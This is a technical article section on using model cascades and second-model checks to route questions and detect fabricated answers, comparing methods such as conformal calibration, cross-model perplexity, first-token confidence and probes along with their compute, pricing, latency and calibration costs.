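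A router usually chooses a model before any model has answered. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The router estimates the chance that the stronger model's answer would win. Its only input is the question, so it can flag hard questions but can't detect whether an answer is fabricated.

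Later routers haven't clearly improved on this. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well. Several recent ones, including commercial products, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives the router a prediction of whether the small model's answer will be right, which a probe makes from the model's internal activations just before it answers. In one test, a cascade from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the unrelated GPT-OSS-20B matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. The paper also applies the method to two siblings, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B.

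Disagreement with the larger model works as a cascade rule only if the larger model reads the small model's answer in a prefill. Gorbett and Jana point out that most of the saving in compute would disappear if the larger model had to write its own answer to every question for comparison. The program could then return the larger model's answer each time.

### Confident fabrications stay with the small model

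A confidence rule accepts the smaller model's answer whenever its confidence is high, so the larger model never checks a confident fabrication. In the earlier example, the larger sibling answered 80% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 50%. Suppose the smaller model is confident on 60% of those questions, split as follows (the numbers are again invented).

| What each model would answer | Confident, so the answer is kept | Unsure, so the question is passed on |
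|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42% | 4% |
| Only the larger right | 10% | 24% |
| Only the smaller right | 2% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 10% |

The cascade answers 42 + 2 + 4 + 24 = 72% of the questions correctly, although it calls the larger model for only 40%. Confident answers from the small model account for 16 of the 28 percentage points of wrong answers, and the larger model would have corrected 10 of those 16. A stricter threshold would send some of them to the larger model, along with many correct answers. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) argues that no threshold can separate a model's confident wrong answers from its correct answers to easy questions.

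They propose calibrating the decision on questions with known answers, and tested this on pairs of siblings from four families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral and Phi). The method is for multiple-choice questions and has four steps:

1. Draw 16 answers from the small model for each calibration question and count how often it picks the right option.
2. Set the highest cutoff that the right option still reaches on a chosen share of these questions, such as 90%.
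3. For a new question, draw 16 answers and keep every option that reaches the cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, return it. Otherwise, call the larger model.

Suppose the small model picks A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. With a cutoff of eight, only A remains, so the program returns it. With a cutoff of four, A and B both remain, so the program calls the larger model.

If a small model picks the same false option all 16 times, that answer still passes this test. The calibration protects against such errors only across a whole set of questions. If the right option is missing from the 16 answers on more than 10% of the calibration questions, the cutoff falls to zero. Every option then remains for every question, so every question goes to the larger model. This probably explains why the Llama cascade kept none of the small model's answers on two hard benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond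 and MMLU-Pro, but 31% on MMLU and 94% on the easier SciQ.

The method was more accurate than the best threshold on agreement or entropy in 49 of 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, tied in 6 and lost in 17. On TruthfulQA, it gained between 0.7 and 3.3 points. However, the researchers chose the best settings for both methods using the test questions. Part of the gain must also come from how the method picks among the larger model's answers, because on MMLU-Pro the Llama cascade passed every question to the larger model and still beat that model's majority vote on the hardest ones.

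### Higher accuracy without fewer fabrications

Developers usually tune a cascade for accuracy. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out that predicting the small model's errors would be enough to decide when to pass a question on only if the larger model were always right. Passing a question on raises accuracy when only the larger model is right and lowers it when only the smaller one is. When both are wrong, accuracy stays the same, and the user gets the larger model's fabrication instead of the smaller one's. In the table above, the cascade sends 40% of the questions to the larger model, which gives false answers to 30% of them (12% of all questions). That is higher than its 20% rate over all questions because the cascade sends it the harder ones.

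Bouchard derives a formula for this effect. For two models, the average gain in accuracy over passing on the same number of questions at random is

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the smaller and the larger model, and AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ measure how well the same score separates each model's right answers from its wrong ones. With accuracies of 50% and 80% and an AUROC₁ of 0.9, the gain is 6.8 points if AUROC₂ is 0.7 but only 3.6 points if AUROC₂ is also 0.9. A score that mostly reflects how obscure a question is will predict both models' errors, so it sends the larger model many questions that model can't answer either.

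Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores, keeping AUROC₁ at 0.90 while making the scores depend increasingly on difficulty that the models share. On SimpleQA, AUROC₂ rose from 0.59 to 0.79, and a gain of 3.2 points over random choice became a loss of 1.8. On TriviaQA, the gain fell from 5.7 points to 2.0. Bouchard also trained two escalation rules on the same numerical summaries of the question and answer. One predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted whether the next model would do better. The second rule gave larger cascade gains on four of five benchmarks, by up to 2.7 points.

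Even a rule that predicts the benefit perfectly only maximizes right answers, which isn't the same as minimizing false ones if the models can decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests a cascade of five models on MATH. Training had penalized false answers heavily for the first model, less for each one after it, and not at all for the last. The cascade moved to the next model whenever one declined to answer.

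| MATH cascade | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four models | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| All five models | 90.0% | 10.0% | under 0.1% |

The last model added 1.4 points of right answers and 3.1 points of false ones, so it is worth including only if a false answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who looks only at accuracy would include it regardless.

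A developer who cares more about fabrication can withhold an answer when the models disagree. Gorbett and Jana tested this on MMLU, using Qwen2.5-7B to check its smaller sibling, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They sorted the small model's answers into five equal groups by cross-model perplexity. Accuracy was 74 points higher in the group with the lowest perplexity than in the group with the highest. When they sorted by the small model's own entropy instead, the gap was 23 points. The small model was right on 42% of all the questions, but on nearly all of those in the lowest-perplexity group.

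The benefit was smaller when Hamidieh and colleagues used five unrelated models and withheld the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty. On HotpotQA, accuracy on the remaining answers was 69.2% when the uncertainty score included the other models and 66.2% with self-consistency alone. On TruthfulQA, including the other models lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

### How much of the gap a rule recovers

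Ong and colleagues measure a rule by the performance gap recovered, the share of the accuracy difference between the two models that the combined system makes up:

performance gap recovered = (system's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (larger model's accuracy − small model's accuracy).

The cascade in the example scored 72%, so it recovered (72 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.73 of the gap by sending 40% of the questions to the second model. Sending a random 40% would recover 0.40. Since the result depends on how many questions the rule sends, Ong and colleagues average it over many thresholds. The table extends the example with invented accuracies for three other thresholds.

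| Questions passed on | System's accuracy | Gap recovered | Gap recovered by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 72% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 78% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Random choice therefore averages 0.5. Gorbett and Jana describe a score of 0 as random, but they use the same formula, so 0.5 is also the baseline for their results. The next table shows average scores for two rules, the small model's own entropy and cross-model perplexity. Each average covers the 12 to 15 pairs per benchmark whose accuracies differ by more than five points.

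| Benchmark | All pairs: entropy | All pairs: perplexity | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B: entropy | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B: perplexity | Llama 1B and 8B: entropy | Llama 1B and 8B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.546 | 0.803 | 0.521 | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.869 |
| TriviaQA, with documents | 0.665 | 0.668 | 0.621 | 0.738 | not reported | not reported |
| TriviaQA, without documents | 0.626 | 0.681 | 0.530 | 0.644 | 0.685 | 0.811 |
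| GSM8K | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.527 | 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.633 |

On MMLU, the small model's entropy was only slightly better than random choice, while perplexity recovered most of the gap. On GSM8K, both were weak. Perplexity did better than entropy for both sibling pairs wherever Gorbett and Jana report them.

The results on TriviaQA without documents fit Bouchard's formula. The small model's entropy detected its errors better than perplexity did, but perplexity was better for deciding which questions to pass to the larger model. The contrast is clearest for Llama-1B with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B, where entropy had an AUROC of 0.840 and recovered 0.653 of the gap, while perplexity had an AUROC of 0.738 and recovered 0.759. This is probably because entropy is high on questions that neither model can answer, whereas perplexity is highest when the larger model favors a different answer.

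If the larger model is right whenever the smaller one is, even a perfect rule averages only 1 minus half the gap between their accuracies. The Qwen2.5 siblings score 24% and 90% on GSM8K, so their limit is about 0.67, and an average of 0.537 is not as bad as it looks. With a gap that wide, a cascade has to send most questions to the larger model anyway.

Trained routers did worse on factual questions unless their training data included similar ones. Ong and colleagues built four routers to choose between GPT-4 and the unrelated Mixtral 8x7B. Trained only on the Chatbot Arena votes, the routers scored 0.47 to 0.52 on MMLU. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers to the training data raised the scores to between 0.57 and 0.60. They also tested the routers without retraining on two sibling pairs, Claude 3 Opus with Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B with 8B, and got scores of 0.66 to 0.77.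 But that test used 160 open-ended requests, and a language model graded the general quality of the answers, so it provides little evidence about fabrication.

### Should the checker see consistent answers?

A check that only issues warnings also needs a rule for when to call the second model. Xue and colleagues skip the second model when the target model's repeated answers are very consistent or very inconsistent. Hamidieh and colleagues reject that rule because they found a second model most informative when the target was most consistent.

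The procedure of Xue and colleagues has two stages:

1. Draw ten answers from the target and calculate the distance within the target, which is low if the answers agree.
2. If the distance is below a lower threshold, accept the answer as true. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer as false. The checker doesn't run in either case.
3. Otherwise, draw ten answers from the checker and calculate the distance between the models. Flag the answer if this distance exceeds a third threshold.

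The user sets the share of questions that may go to the checker, and the program tunes the thresholds on questions with known answers. The next table shows the share that had to go to the checker to keep a given part of the maximum gain in AUROC. Llama-3-70B was the checker, and the figures are averages over several targets, most of which were not its siblings.

| Part of the gain kept | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
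|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53% | 52% |
| 90% | 83% | 70.5% | 65% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72% |

Keeping 95% of the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. The "middle" range then includes most questions, so the checker must also assess many answers that are fairly consistent or fairly inconsistent. Xue and colleagues don't report how many of the skipped questions had highly consistent answers and how many had highly inconsistent ones.

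The paper's singer example shows the risk of not calling the checker when the target's answers are consistent. The distance between those answers was only 0.183, so with a lower threshold of 0.2 the program would accept the false answer unchecked.

Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from their ten tasks and sorted them into thirds by self-consistency. Their epistemic score is the target model's agreement with itself (S) minus its agreement with other models (C). It separated false answers from true ones best in the most consistent third, and this difference faded as the target's answers became more varied. Part of the reason is that S − C can't exceed S unless C is negative. When the target's answers vary, S is small, so the score has little room to distinguish true answers from false ones. This limit doesn't explain the gap between false and true answers in the most consistent 5%,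 mentioned earlier.

Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Xue and colleagues measured how much detection improves across all questions for a given number of calls. Hamidieh and colleagues measured how well disagreement separates true from false answers at a given level of self-consistency. The table shows how the two measures can differ on a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, assuming the checker is more reliable on the consistent answers.

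| Target's repeated answers | Questions | False answers | False answers the checker catches | True answers it flags | False answers caught per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the same | 600 | 40 | 36 (90%) | 28 (5%) | 6 |
| Mixed | 300 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 15 (10%) | 40 |
| Nearly all different | 100 | 90 | not called | not called | – |

The program flags the last group without calling the checker, which catches 90 false answers. Calling the checker only for the mixed group takes 300 calls and brings the total to 210 of the 280 false answers. Checking the consistent group as well takes another 600 calls and catches 36 more. The checker makes fewer mistakes on consistent answers, but most of them are true, so each call catches fewer false ones.

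With a limited budget, a user who wants to catch as many errors as possible should start with the mixed answers. But the 40 errors in the first group are confident fabrications that repeated questioning can't expose, so a user who wants the second model to catch them has to check consistent answers too. This matters more for stronger targets, since Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes. As a possible compromise, a larger sibling could read the consistent answers in a prefill and write its own answers only for the mixed group, but neither study tested this.

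## What does the check cost in use?

For a short factual question, asking a second model costs a fraction of a cent. The alarms can cost far more, because a person or another system has to deal with each one.

### Counting the computation

Reading or writing a token takes arithmetic roughly in proportion to a model's size. Xue and colleagues use this to estimate what a second model adds to self-consistency when each model gives ten answers:

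added computation = share of questions checked × checker's size / target's size.

If a 70-billion-parameter model checks every answer from a 7-billion-parameter one, the checks take ten times as much computation as generating the answers. Checking 40% of the answers takes four times as much. If the small model instead checks every answer from the large one, the checks add a tenth to the large model's computation.

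The increase is much larger when compared with answering once. If one answer from the 7-billion-parameter model is one unit of work, the original answer and ten samples take 11 units and the checker's ten samples take 100, for a total of 111. Using ten samples is partly a convention. Xue and colleagues note that the benefit levels off after three to five samples, so taking five from each model would roughly halve the work.

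The formula leaves out the entailment model. If that model has 1 billion parameters, its 200 comparisons per question add about 57 units, though it can process many of them at once.

Size here means the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion per token, and Xue and colleagues found that it performed exceptionally well as a checker with very little computation.

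Simpler forms of the check need less work. Gorbett and Jana compared several methods on pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points. In most pairs, the two models were unrelated. The table shows mean AUROC.

| Method | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA, with documents | TriviaQA, without documents | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | One prefill by the checker | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
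| Cross-model entropy | One prefill by the checker | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Matching written answers | One answer by the checker | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers by the target, plus an entailment model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Writing an answer uses an estimated 1 to T times the resources of a prefill, where T is the answer's length in tokens, and semantic entropy uses an estimated 10 to 10T times the resources. The actual figures depend on the hardware, because reading and writing a token take about the same arithmetic, but a model that writes has to fetch its parameters from memory again for every token.

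These estimates ignore the difference in size between the models. Semantic entropy samples only from the target, which is often the smaller one. Generating ten answers with Qwen2.5-0.5B takes about as much arithmetic as generating one with a 5-billion-parameter model, which is less than Qwen2.5-7B needs to read a single answer. Repeated sampling from a very small target can therefore take less arithmetic than a prefill by a large checker, not counting the entailment model.

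### Current prices for two siblings

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are current OpenAI models from the same family. Their sizes aren't public. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives Astra's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and Sol's as $2 and $10. Astra therefore costs four times as much as Sol for both reading and writing.

Suppose each question has 100 tokens, each answer has 50, and the model does no reasoning before it answers. A million answers would then cost $700 from Sol and $2,800 from Astra. The table shows how much each form of the check would add, excluding the cost of the entailment model.

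| Form of the check | Astra checks Sol | Sol checks Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One prefill | $1,200 (1.7 times the target's cost) | $300 (0.1 times) |
| One extra answer | $2,800 (4 times) | $700 (0.25 times) |
| Ten samples from each model | $35,000 (50 times) | $35,000 (12.5 times) |

The formula of Xue and colleagues gives the added cost of the check if price replaces model size. Using Astra to check Sol adds 4 times the cost of Sol's self-consistency, or 1.6 times if Astra checks only 40% of the questions. Using Sol to check Astra adds a quarter of the cost of Astra's self-consistency.

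An unrelated checker needn't cost more than a sibling. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. A much smaller sibling can cost far less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Luna came out in September at 10 cents and 50 cents, which is one-eightieth of Astra's prices.

OpenAI charges 30% less for requests when it can take up to two hours to complete them, and 40% less when it can take up to eight. These discounts suit an overnight audit of past answers, but not a check that holds back an answer until the answer passes.

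### Delay, memory and long reasoning

A checker that writes its own answer can start at the same time as the target, so the user waits for the slower of the two and then for the comparison. A prefill can't start until the target has finished, but it is quick. The two-stage procedure of Xue and colleagues takes longer, because the checker starts only after the program has compared the target's ten answers. With any of these methods, the user can read the answer as the target writes it only if the warning may come afterwards. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, which could shorten the wait, but it costs twice as much.

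People who run their own models also need memory for the second one. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140. Mixtral needs about 93 gigabytes because all its parameters have to be available. The checker normally has to stay loaded even if it checks only one answer in ten, so selective checking saves computation but not memory. Systems that use speculative decoding already keep two siblings loaded, so the check needs little extra memory there.

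Reasoning can raise the cost much further. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and customers usually pay for it as output. If Sol and Astra each reason for 2,000 tokens, a million answers cost $20,700 from Sol and $82,800 from Astra, about 30 times as much as before. A prefill over Sol's short final answer would still cost $1,200, but Astra would then evaluate the answer without reasoning first.

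Customers can ask for less reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* recommends a lower effort setting for speed and fewer tokens. Customers can turn reasoning off entirely for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Gorbett and Jana suggest scoring only the final answer of a long solution to save computation. On GSM8K, this was nearly as good as scoring the whole solution for deciding when to call the larger model, recovering 0.665 of the performance gap on average compared with 0.682. But if the working stays in the checker's context, the checker still has to process it. Removing the working would save that computation, but the checker would then have to score the answer without the steps that led to it.

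### Which services return token probabilities?

A customer who gets only text can compare written answers, but the other methods need more access.

| What the user can get | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Matching answers, semantic entropy, distance between the models |
| Probabilities of the tokens a model writes | Also the model's own entropy and first-token confidence |
| The model itself, to run on the user's hardware | Also cross-model perplexity, cross-model entropy and probes |

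Major providers have withdrawn token probabilities from some of their newer models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't return them. It also doesn't accept a temperature setting, so customers can repeat a question but can't use Mayne's method of comparing a low temperature with a high one. Neither feature appears in the changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, so customers would have to test for them.

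Support for token probabilities was unreliable in the previous generation of models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 returned probabilities for the tokens they generated, but requests that also asked for at least two likely alternatives often caused server errors.

Google added the feature to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that it had stopped working overnight. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that the change was intentional and that Gemini 3 models no longer return probabilities. The reply predates Gemini 4 and doesn't cover it.

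Even where these services return probabilities, they return them for the tokens the model itself writes, but cross-model perplexity requires the checker's probabilities for the target's words. If the answer is a single token, such as a multiple-choice letter, a customer can get around this by having the checker answer and looking for the target's letter among the likely alternatives. For longer answers, the prefill prices in the table above are mostly theoretical, and the method is practical mainly for people who run open models such as Gemma 4 or Qwen.

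### What an alarm costs

In the earlier worked example, the smaller sibling's disagreement flagged half of the larger one's answers, and about a third of the flags were correct. At that rate, a million questions would produce 500,000 flags, 160,000 on false answers and 340,000 on true ones. Another 40,000 false answers would go unflagged.

The simplest response is to refuse to answer the flagged questions. The error rate then falls from 20% to 8%, with 500,000 questions still answered, but users lose 340,000 true answers along with 160,000 false ones. Refusing is therefore better only if a false answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a true answer does good (340/160).

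Human review keeps most of the true answers but is expensive. Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes per answer and earns $30 an hour, so each alarm costs $1 to review. Reviewing every alarm would take about 16,700 hours and cost $500,000, while asking Sol every question once more costs $700. Each false answer found costs $1 divided by the precision, which is $3.13 at 32% precision. If the smaller model were the target, precision would be 92% and each false answer found would cost $1.09.

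Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents before answering again, costs less. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the usual price for the text the model reads. For two older models, it bills a fixed 8,000 tokens of search results per call. If Astra reads that much for each flagged question, the searches cost $5,000, the reading $32,000 and the new answers $1,400, or about $38,000 in total. Searching for all million questions would cost about $77,000. Searching only for flagged questions saves about half of that, but Astra then does no search for the 40,000 errors that the check misses.

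The program could also pass each flagged question to a stronger model. If the target is the larger sibling, its family may have nothing stronger, and the program would then need another developer's model. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, getting a third model's answer to every flagged question costs $1,400. This is much cheaper than searching, but it adds no outside evidence, and a strong model from another developer may share the target's errors.

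| Response to 500,000 alarms | Added cost | What happens to the 160,000 false answers | What happens to the 340,000 true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None | Users don't see them | Users lose them |
| Human review | $500,000 | The reviewer can correct them | They arrive late |
| Web search by Astra | About $38,000 | The model can correct them if it finds good sources | The model may keep them or replace them with errors |
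| A third model | $1,400 | The third model may correct or repeat them | The third model may wrongly reject them |

### Setting the threshold, and setting it again

Gorbett and Jana describe their scores as label-free, which is true of the ranking. A user can flag the 20% of answers with the highest perplexity without knowing which are false. But someone has to mark a sample of the answers as true or false to find out how many of those flags are justified, or to choose a threshold that gives a certain precision.

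Xue and colleagues used 400 questions with known answers to set their thresholds. The thresholds worked about as well on other questions from the same dataset as on the original ones. They also prove a limit on how far the AUROC can fall on new questions. With high probability, the drop is at most 2ε, where

ε = √((ln m₁ + ln m₂) / n).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of values tried for the two thresholds, and n is the number of labeled answers of the rarer kind, true or false. With 20 values for each threshold and 80 false answers among the 400, ε is 0.27. The drop could then be as large as 0.55, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Guaranteeing a drop of at most 0.05 would take about 9,600 false answers. The thresholds did far better than the guarantee in practice, but because n counts only the rarer kind of answer, accurate targets need more labeled questions for calibration. A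 model that is wrong 5% of the time needs four times as many as one that is wrong 20% of the time to provide the same number of false answers.

The thresholds also depend on the subject. Gabriel and Wang recommend calibrating them for each domain and reporting the error rate and the share of questions answered at several settings.

An update to either model can change how often the two disagree, so the user has to label answers and set the threshold again. According to its changelog, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and new versions of both Astra and Sol on 17 November. Anyone who always used the newest pair would have had to set the threshold three times in eight weeks. At two minutes per question, labeling 400 answers takes about 13 hours each time.

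Staying with one named version reduces the work, but that version can still change. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations if they used images. The name "chat-latest" always refers to the current ChatGPT model, so the model behind it changed when OpenAI released replacements in August, October and November.

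### What the same money buys from one model

At the prices above, one answer from Astra costs as much as four extra answers from Sol. Four extra samples provide most of the benefit of repeated sampling, so the same money buys roughly either self-consistency or a second opinion. In Gorbett and Jana's results, one answer from the checker was clearly better than ten from the target on MMLU and GSM8K. On TriviaQA without documents, which is a better test of fabrication, semantic entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.804 to 0.789.

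First-token confidence needs no extra answers at all. Gabriel and Wang calculate it from the model's 100 most likely tokens at the first meaningful position in the answer:

confidence = 1 − H / ln 100.

H is the entropy of those tokens' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The confidence is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0.85 if two tokens have half each. The table compares mean AUROC over the three models.

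| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning with ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant lead over agreement in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, but it requires one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two added only about 0.02. Anyone with access to token probabilities should therefore test whether a second model improves on first-token confidence before paying for one.

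Semantic entropy does less well when tested on a wider range of tasks. In *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B over seven benchmarks that included trivia, arithmetic and code. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the model's perplexity and 0.52 for its stated confidence.

Probes have much higher published scores. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that the activations for false answers differ from those for true ones mainly by a shift in one direction. A score based on that direction alone reached an AUROC of 0.834, averaged over three models and three datasets. A logistic regression on all the activations in the best layer reached 0.952. When they removed that direction from the data, detection fell to chance.

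The probe also takes little compute to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. Choosing the best layers and training on 5,000 labeled examples took about 35 seconds. But the models in this test read prepared pairs of true and false answers. The 0.952 therefore doesn't measure how well a probe would detect a model's own fabrications, and it isn't comparable with the scores for first-token confidence.

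A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. When Deng and colleagues trained a detector on one model's activations and applied it to another's, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe works nearly as well on text written by another model, but in their test the probe's own model read that text. A user who replaces the target model can therefore keep the old one to read the new one's answers, which requires a prefill, or label new answers and train a new probe.

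None of the methods based on a model's own uncertainty reliably detects a confident falsehood, and this matters more for some models than for others. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four models each question three times. Among the questions with three wrong answers, they separated those where at least two answers matched from those where all three differed. For example, one model said three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when his sport is football. The table gives ranges over three sets of factual questions. The last two columns show how well disagreement among the three answers separated each kind of error from true answers.

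| Model | Share of errors that repeat | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59–77% | 0.48–0.54 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62–67% | 0.40–0.55 | 0.84–0.93 |
| LLaDA-8B | 65–77% | 0.48–0.52 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Dream-7B | 16–30% | 0.34–0.51 | 0.80–0.88 |

The last two models are diffusion models, which refine a whole answer over many steps instead of writing it token by token. Part of the difference between the last two columns is automatic, because agreement is used both to sort the errors and to score them. Darshan and colleagues therefore also measured how much the full responses differed in wording and in meaning. With those measures, varying errors were still easier to detect, by 0.08 to 0.29.

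One model can repeat the same error on a question where another model's errors vary. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error on 248. Dream repeated its own error on only 67 of those 248. The two models aren't siblings, so siblings may differ less.

A detector's average score therefore depends heavily on how many of the target's errors repeat. Suppose self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.5 on repeated errors and 0.9 on varying ones. Its overall AUROC is then 0.62 for a model that repeats 70% of its errors and 0.82 for one that repeats 20%. A user can estimate this share by asking the target each labeled calibration question three times. If most of the errors vary, self-consistency may be enough. If most repeat, more samples won't help much, and the money is better spent on a second model.
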